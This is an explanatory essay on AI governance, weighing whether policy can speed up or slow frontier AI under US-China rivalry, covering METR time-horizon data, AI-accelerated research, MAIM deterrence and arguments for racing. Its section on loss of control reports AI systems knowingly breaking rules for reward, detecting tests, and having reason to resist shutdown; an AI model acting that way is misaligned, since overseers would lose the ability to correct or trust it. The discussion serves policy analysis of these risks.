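# Whether Policy Can Speed Up or Slow Down AI Development Under Great-Power Competition

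## What speeding up or slowing down AI means, and why rivalry is dangerous

AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and agreements shape artificial intelligence. One of its questions is whether a government can choose how fast AI develops while a rival is also building it. Today this mostly concerns the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront. Some people want the United States to go faster so that it reaches the most powerful systems before China does. Others want both countries to slow down or stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead proposes that each state deter the other from any sudden bid for dominance while continuing to strengthen its own economy and armed forces with AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company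 Scale AI.

All these people talk about speed, and they often mean different things by it.

### Four meanings of "faster"

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building the next ones. Its pace is how fast the capability of those systems grows. Someone who warns that AI is advancing faster than safety research is talking about the pace of the world's frontier, whichever country sets it. A country's own pace is how fast its best laboratories improve, whether or not others are ahead of them. The lead is the gap between two countries or companies, usually given in months. The speed of release and adoption is how soon a finished system reaches the public, business and the armed forces. A laboratory can hold a model back for half a year without slowing the training of the next one.

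A policy can have different effects on the world's frontier pace, each country's own pace, and the lead one country has over another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that both improve at the same steady rate. Washington then cuts off sales of advanced chips, and Chinese progress slows by a quarter. A year later the Chinese laboratories have made nine months' worth of progress instead of twelve, and the American lead has grown to eleven months. The policy has slowed China but not the frontier pace, because American laboratories set that pace. Now suppose instead that Washington pays for more data centres at home while Chinese spies copy each American model soon after its training ends. The frontier pace and China's own pace both rise, but the American lead lasts only as long as the spies take to copy each new model.

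The confusion affects real decisions. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. That is fair if racing means protecting a lead. But extra chips should also raise China's own pace, so a person worried about the total amount of AI capability in the world could describe the same sales as acceleration. (Either description also needs a baseline, the course events would have taken without the policy.)

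### What the pace depends on

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, comes chiefly from specialised chips. For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and compute, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that investment in training had doubled every year for most of that time. They compare chips to uranium because a state can count and control both. Taiwan makes a large share of the advanced chips. Chips need electricity, so the time it takes to build a power station or connect a data centre to the grid limits how fast a country can add compute. Better AI systems attract investors, whose money pays for more chips and electricity.

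Research ideas, such as better training methods, get more capability out of the same chips. Unlike chips, they can be used by anyone once they are published or stolen. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, controlling chips can only delay superintelligence. Research ideas come from skilled people, whom a government can attract or turn away through its immigration rules. These people also need compute to test whether their ideas work.

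AI systems now do AI research alongside people, which creates a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into steps. A more capable model does more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which in turn produces a more capable model. If AI systems came to run the whole loop without people, the result would be what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion.

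The middle step is the doubtful one, because labour is only one ingredient of research effort. In a laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips, most of the researchers might be left waiting for chips. Davidson thinks recent experience at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, rules out the strongest form of this objection, because AI labour there has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of chips. Such a shortage could still limit progress later, and some new methods may work only at scales of training that need more chips.

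### How fast the frontier is moving

The best-known measure of the pace is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system try the same tasks several times each. Success becomes rarer as the human time t grows, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

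p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply that chance falls. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months increases the horizon about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

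The 27-hour figure is how long the task takes a person, and AI systems usually finish much sooner. It does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and that the people who set the human times started without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's older model GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third.

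The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

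Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. For AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take people thirty, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve. But the best models passed that range some time ago, and above it Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, so this finding is no reason to discount the recent doublings.

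A better reason for caution is the kind of work the tasks represent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer and developers can train a model on the result. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

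Even so, the laboratories delegate a good deal of research to their models. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

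METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI is speeding up frontier development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration,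 which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it.

### How a race could ruin both sides

Fast AI progress becomes dangerous when two nuclear powers each fear that the other will develop advanced AI first, but it need not be dangerous in itself. It might make countries richer and less inclined to fight, and AI could help them monitor arms control agreements.

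Such powers have so far kept the peace partly through mutual assured destruction, in which each country could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. This requires weapons that would survive the first strike, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. Neither country can then gain by striking first. Both governments must also believe their missiles would survive, since a government that doubts this has a reason to fire them early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang credit mutual assured destruction in part for the absence of nuclear war, and they model their own proposal for AI on it. Under that proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues, however, think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually.

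AI could weaken this balance by making the surviving weapons vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean" in which AI finds the submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop whatever remains. A country with these would hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such systems would work, because the other side could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon may well be right about the engineering, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to launch in a crisis. Such fears are hard to settle because AI can't be counted the way planes can, and two governments might go to war each believing that it had the better systems. A government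 that believed it was falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. These dangers depend heavily on how quickly armed forces adopt AI, which a limit on training new models would not directly address.

The country that is behind might also attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. States have fought preventive wars for this reason, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. There are good reasons to doubt that either country would attack over AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine bombing a nuclear power's data centres over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington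 risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's best systems were already rapidly improving themselves. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many of the chips come from there.

Loss of control is the one danger with no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than writing its goals into it directly, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A system may therefore act differently once it is deployed. One with badly chosen goals would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it with almost any aim. Current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. None of this proves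 that a superintelligence would escape human control, but in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon objects that one cannot usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of, while Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

Rivalry makes this danger worse because a laboratory in a hurry has less time for safety work and more reason to assign its researchers to other projects. Secrecy also keeps the two countries from sharing what they learn. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. Caution on one side is not enough, because if several developers disagree about what is safe, the least careful one may determine the risk for everyone. A loss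 of control would harm the country that came second as well as the winner.

A long lead would help with this problem because the leading country could spend some of that time on safety and still finish first. But as the lead grew, the rival country would have more reason to strike while it still could.

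## The strategy of stabilising AI progress through deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025, starts from the idea that a state may be tempted to strike a rival that is pulling ahead. They expect any great power to interfere if another comes close to superintelligence, and they think governments can use this expectation to hold back the most dangerous kind of AI development while the rest continues. They write that their proposed measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They compare their strategy with three others and reject all three.

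### The alternatives

Supporters of a hands-off strategy oppose government tests and other requirements for AI companies because they fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win. They would sell advanced chips to any buyer, including China, and let American companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough chips can run the model.) They consider these policies safe because they think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also call the strategy incoherent, presumably because a government that wants to beat China should not supply it with chips and models.

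A moratorium would stop AI development, either now or once tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, such as hacking. But armed forces want these abilities, so a test result meant to trigger a pause would give them a reason to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would not help much, because neither government could check whether the other was still working in secret. They expect states to break any such treaty unless a threat of force backs it.

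Their third target is a state project to build superintelligence first and so gain a monopoly on power. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a similar project in 2024, calling it a Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a desert compound full of chips and leading researchers, which satellites would soon find. China would not wait for the result, because it would see the attempt itself as a grave escalation, even if the project went well and produced no new weapon. The United States might also lose the race. Hendrycks told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that the competition had become much closer over the previous year and that neither country could count on a substantial lead.

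An international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be a gentler version of the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it only briefly because, they say, policymakers have shown less interest in it. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether a consortium would work.

The list omits other strategies, so showing that three of them fail does not establish the fourth. A government could let its companies build as fast as they like while denying chips to its rival, which is neither a hands-off policy nor a state monopoly. Two governments could also agree to a moratorium and enforce it with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues argue only against a voluntary moratorium.

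### How deterrence would work

Their own proposal, the Multipolar Strategy, combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness at home. Deterrence is meant to restrain the pace of AI development, and its logic is easiest to follow from the position of the country that is behind.

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it can undermine China's security, and if it loses control, every country is in danger. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, presents this in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* as a dilemma for the country building the system, since its rivals have a reason to interfere either way. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to interfere if they believed the project might succeed, even if they didn't know whether American engineers could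 control a superintelligence. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

A rival could interfere through espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary, or that a state could protect a large project well enough. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. A government that understands this should expect to lose the project before benefiting from it, and should therefore not begin. This form of deterrence is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

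The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, explain that MAIM threatens to disable a project before it can do harm, rather than to retaliate afterwards. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore does not need weapons that would survive a first strike. It also matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent whoever is responsible. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent war for as long as the weapons exist, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

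Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly adds 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. Its research labour would grow 50,000-fold, though progress would speed up by much less if chips ran short. Hendrycks and Khoja would not count the work that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 as a recursion, because people supervised it.

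Deterrence is meant to limit how fast frontier AI advances. Companies could continue human-directed research as fast as they can, but they would be deterred from removing humans from the process, which might make progress much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threats would have some effect even on a government determined to race. It would have to divert money from research to protection, and it would have a reason to prefer methods that alarmed its rivals less.

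*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation between the great powers, likewise expects mutual deterrence to slow both countries' AI development, though not to stop it permanently. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, the deterrence regime includes limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against its rivals. At least for a recursion, such limits follow from the threat, because a government that promises to disable its rival's recursion cannot safely start one of its own.

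Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to maintain the balance. They cite as precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. Each government would also state in advance which steps it might take and in what order, so that its rival would not mistake a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They want new data centres built far from cities. Inspections would help governments distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve consumers. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. Finally, they propose a joint off-switch.

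### What the other two parts do to the pace

Deterrence works only on those with something to lose, so it does little against terrorists. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from them and from small pariah states. Governments would keep records of who owns advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish smuggling. Companies would guard the weights of their most dangerous models and train the models to refuse requests for help with weapons.

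Little of this should affect the pace of frontier AI development, because terrorists are not at the frontier. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks separates keeping chips from terrorists, which is the paper's main concern, from keeping them from powerful states. The second might be worth considering, but great powers are much more likely to cooperate on the first, because each wants to know where the chips are. Required safety tests would also take little time. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for malicious uses before release takes about a week.

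Hendrycks recommends protecting models against terrorists and disloyal employees, and puts much less weight on protecting them against a superpower. Security against a superpower would take years and make American companies less competitive. It would also hide their projects from China, which could make China more nervous. Leaving models open to Chinese spies would keep the American lead short. This may be an advantage in a strategy that depends on neither side getting far ahead, though it would be a serious defect in an ordinary strategy of competition.

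The strategy's remaining part, competitiveness, encourages speed. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and its allies to make advanced chips at home, admit more foreign AI scientists, build more drones and carefully bring AI into military command. They also propose legally requiring AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, to take reasonable care not to harm the public, refrain from lying, and stay loyal to the person they serve. Governments would also prepare for mass automation, perhaps by taxing AI services or by giving every citizen control over a share of compute.

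In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks assumed that companies would go as fast as they could, and hoped that the contest between states would later move to robots, chips and drones. The Soviet Union and the United States kept competing after both had nuclear weapons, but by then neither was trying to gain a nuclear monopoly.

These measures could affect the pace of AI progress in different ways. A chip factory in Arizona would add to the world's compute and speed up progress if Taiwan kept producing, and would keep progress from collapsing if an invasion halted production there. A scientist who moved from Beijing to California would help the United States at China's expense, but the effect on frontier progress is uncertain. Wider use of AI would bring companies more revenue, some of which they would spend on training the next models. A contest over drones might draw engineers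 away from frontier research or lead governments to fund more of it. Whether the strategy speeds up AI on balance therefore depends on how much the competitiveness measures add to progress below the ceiling that deterrence imposes.

### Why neither speed nor delay is enough

The argument below is a reconstruction, since Hendrycks and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a single argument. The words in brackets show which premises they state and which had to be added.

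1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. (Stated)
2. States will act to prevent such a threat if they can. (Stated)
3. Great powers can disable one another's largest AI projects, and protecting those projects would be slow and very expensive. (Stated)
4. So a state that races toward superintelligence alone will provoke sabotage or war. (From 1, 2 and 3)
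5. States will keep to a general halt only if they can detect cheating and enforce the rules. (Stated)
6. They cannot do this for a general halt. (Stated for a voluntary halt, supplied for an enforced one)
7. So a general halt will fail. (From 5 and 6)
8. A state that slowed down alone would lose economic and military strength without removing the danger. (Supplied)
9. States can distinguish destabilising AI projects from ordinary ones. (Stated)
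10. Ordinary AI progress will not lead to the same dangers by smaller steps. (Supplied)
11. So a state should deter destabilising projects and press ahead with ordinary ones. (From 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10)

The case against racing is the stronger half of the argument. Premises 1 to 3 are debatable, and critics have disputed all of them, but together they give a government a good reason not to pursue superintelligence unilaterally.

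The case against slowing down has a gap at premise 6. According to premise 3, great powers can disable one another's largest AI projects. If they can also tell when a project has become dangerous enough to disable, they already have some of the means to enforce a wider halt. A general halt would be harder to police because it would cover many more projects, but the difference is one of degree. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to granting this. They describe inspections and threats of sabotage as the scaffolding for enforceable agreements, and they object to voluntary halts because nobody could detect and stop violations. The rest of the argument shows that a halt needs enforcement, but not that an enforced halt would be worse than continued growth.

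That conclusion follows only if ordinary progress is worth having and reasonably safe. Hendrycks and colleagues clearly think it is worth having, since they expect it to bring great wealth and perhaps better relations between states. Its safety, which is premise 10, is harder to establish. They warn that, even without recursion, people may gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they lose effective control. The remedies they propose for this, better forecasting and the legal duties for AI agents, are much weaker than the threat of sabotage.

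Premise 10 also exposes a tension within the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but they also say that access to AI chips may come to define a nation's power, and they urge Western countries to secure more of them. If these efforts gave one country a large lead, the country that was behind would have the same reason to interfere with ordinary data centres that it now has to interfere with a recursion. The strategy therefore works only if the great powers grow at roughly similar rates, or if the weaker one at least believes that it can keep up.

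### Medium control and a supervised recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues place their position between two extremes in a table of low, medium and high control, and they recommend the middle column in every row. These are the rows that matter most for the pace:

| | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the risks | Accelerate without restrictions | Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness | Pause AI |
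| Who has models that could serve as weapons | Everyone, including rogue states | Several responsible states | One state with a monopoly |
| Government control of AI at home | None | Light rules, such as required testing and clearer liability | Nationalisation |
| Protection against theft | Ordinary corporate security | Security against well-funded terrorists | Security against the most capable states |
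| Historical precedent | Biological Weapons Convention | International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors | Baruch Plan |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put the world's dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Hendrycks and colleagues would not grant AI systems rights for the foreseeable future. They would hold AI systems to the spirit of existing law without making them refuse everything that might offend somebody.

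The table's columns show how much control a government would have over AI and leave open how fast the frontier would move, although the top row encourages reading them as fast, moderate and slow. The high-control column contains both a pause, which would slow the frontier, and a state monopoly, which the table identifies with an AI Manhattan Project and which would probably speed it up. Medium control can also go with almost any pace below a recursion. A government could require tests, track its chips, respect the ban on recursion and still double its spending on compute every year.

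Hendrycks and colleagues say the stand-off should not last for decades. A state wanting to build more capable AI without provoking sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections, which could gradually replace some of the spying. Economic growth might also make leaders less willing to risk a conflict. Once tensions had eased, several states could agree how to share the benefits and then begin a slow, jointly supervised intelligence recursion that would lead to superintelligence.

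For this final stage, Hendrycks and colleagues want the risk of losing control of AI to stay near three in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton set that limit before the first atomic test for the risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's scientists could calculate that risk from known physics, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the risk from a recursion. The paper's conclusion sets no date for the joint recursion and names no body to supervise it. If the supervisors took the threshold literally, the slow recursion might never begin, and the strategy would amount to an indefinite ban on one kind of research.

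### Whether MAIM already exists

In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that the AI superpowers face. In their executive summary they write, more cautiously, that the world is approaching this condition. Later that month Hendrycks was more cautious still, telling Frazier and colleagues that the paper described where the world might be in the future, without claiming that China was thinking in these terms yet.

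The statements are consistent if one distinguishes vulnerability from deterrence. AI projects were already vulnerable to sabotage in 2025, but a threat deters only a government that knows about it and takes it seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM requires states to recognise their situation collectively. By that standard, deterrence mostly did not exist when they wrote.

MAIM's proponents were describing it, but they also wanted governments to make it more stable. In a comment on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a LessWrong moderator who otherwise admired the work complained that it kept presenting its goals as inevitable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes two claims. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative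 MAIM is the judgment that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts rough numbers on the prediction. There is about a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will interfere enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives

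0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about one chance in four. Delaney describes this as the probability that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But the delay is already part of the second step, so the chance of a six-month delay on these figures is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China causes such a delay and the United States then gives way. All three inputs are one researcher's judgments. Still, they suggest that interference could affect the pace even if it failed to produce a stable stand-off.

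No probability of this kind can settle whether MAIM is desirable. For that, Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not try to stop. The value of the slowdown depends on how likely researchers are to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on how good a future shared with China would be. The value of the race depends on the chance of solving alignment with less time and on how good a future under American dominance would be. One can combine these into a single condition. MAIM is the better choice if

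(1 − e) × a₁ × S + e × W > a₂ × D

where e is the chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war, a₁ and a₂ are the chances of solving alignment with and without the extra time, S and D are the values of the shared future and the American-dominated one, and W is the value of what remains after a nuclear war. A failure to solve alignment counts as zero.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the extra time under MAIM raises the chance of solving alignment from 60% to 80%, that a future shared with China is as good as an American-led one, and that a nuclear war is as bad as a failure of alignment. MAIM is then better than racing as long as its risk of nuclear war is below 25%. If the shared future is only three quarters as good, MAIM is no better than racing at any level of risk. The comparison favours racing, because it assumes that an unopposed race carries no risk of war. Hendrycks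 and Khoja would reject that assumption, since they think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create.

The two judgments lead to opposite policies. As Delaney explains, someone who prefers MAIM should want American data centres to stay visible and somewhat vulnerable, and Chinese leaders to worry more about superintelligence. Someone who prefers an American race should want hardened data centres and a credible threat of severe retaliation for sabotage. Both can support research on alignment and verification.

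The distinction also affects how much of a slowdown can be credited to policy. If rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance whatever the United States officially decided, the resulting delay would happen without the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja call this default unstructured preemption, in which governments act on poor information and without agreed limits. The strategy would make the sabotage more predictable and less likely to start a war, but it might add little or nothing to the delay. If rivals would otherwise do nothing, which Delaney's figures suggest is more likely than not, persuading them to make credible threats would itself be a way to slow AI development.

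## The case for going faster

People give four main reasons for developing AI faster. Some want a democracy to build the most powerful systems first, and some warn that any country that holds back will lose its lead. Others think a long wait for advanced AI is dangerous in itself, or that people will die because of the delay. Only the first two arguments depend on beating China, since a cure for cancer would help patients just as much whichever country found it.

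In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out and reject the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They define a country as racing if its choices about frontier AI aim mainly to speed up its own development and reach AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rivals'. A government that paid for data centres to improve medicine would not be racing in this sense, however fast its laboratories advanced.

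### A democracy must lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a long essay in 2024 that made the best-known early case for an American lead in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it has reportedly influenced American policy circles.

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and soon.
2. A country that has it will be able to overpower any country that does not, perhaps with a lead of only months.
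3. An authoritarian government with that power could make its rule permanent.
4. China could get there first.
5. So the United States and its allies must get there first, with time to spare.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, mainly because the coalition had better weapons. Superintelligence might compress a century of military research into less than a decade. The third premise rests on the fact that dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might disobey them, while robots would not. The fourth rests on China's ability to build power stations much faster than the United States, and on Aschenbrenner's view that American laboratories were so badly guarded that Chinese spies could steal the research ideas China lacked.

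The US government reached the same conclusion in *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan of July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

President Trump repeated the point in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation might be needed, and thought that winning would help with the risks. A day later he took a harsher tone, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in posts reported in Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a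 "STRONG AND SMART" president, in a passage quoted by Chitwood (2026) in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart…'*.

Trump and Aschenbrenner want the same lead for different reasons. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and wants the United States far enough ahead that it could pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute to safety research. A two-month lead would be too short for that. Trump does not think the danger is real, so he sees no reason to pause. Only Aschenbrenner's argument addresses concerns about safety.

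The argument supports a larger American lead. It supports faster development of frontier AI only where that is the way to enlarge the lead, and often it isn't. For example, properly securing American laboratories, as Aschenbrenner urges, would lengthen the lead without improving any model.

The premise about a lead of months is the most doubtful. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that the technological gap in the Gulf War was twenty or thirty years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI capability as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it could dominate one at level 29. A rival that was falling behind could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

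Aschenbrenner's essay contains a reply to the point about levels. In an intelligence recursion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a recursion would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and a government can't use AI to dominate anyone unless it controls that AI. That is a good answer to someone who expects to win safely, but it won't reassure someone who thinks China might take the same gamble and succeed.

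Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China ran good enough models in more factories and vehicles. A lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another, for instance by allowing cyberattacks that the other could neither detect nor recover from. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might provoke Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects.

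These replies do not refute a more modest argument. Even if no country can gain a decisive advantage, the United States has good reason not to fall far behind in cyber defence or drones, and Bauschard agrees that it should not. But this argument only supports keeping up with China, a much smaller goal than winning a race.

### Restraint hands over the lead

Amodei's critics can argue against a slowdown without a theory of world domination. They need three premises: that Chinese laboratories would continue if American ones slowed down, that the Chinese laboratories would then overtake the American ones, and that being overtaken would be worse than the risks the slowdown was meant to reduce.

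Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says there are two ways to win, either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because it would put inspectors in laboratories and require a way to withdraw a model after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. China is already ahead in the open-weight contest. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

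The early reactions to Amodei's proposal gave the critics some support. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump and Chinese state media each thought a slowdown would help the other's country. This is a bad start for a negotiation, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would refuse an agreement that bound both countries equally.

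Amodei accepts much of the argument. Bauschard reports that Amodei would have the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead. How long they could do this depends on how much they slowed. Suppose that the lead is L months and that American laboratories, which had been improving at the same rate as Chinese ones, drop to a fraction r of their old pace while the Chinese continue as before. The Chinese catch up after

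L / (1 − r) months.

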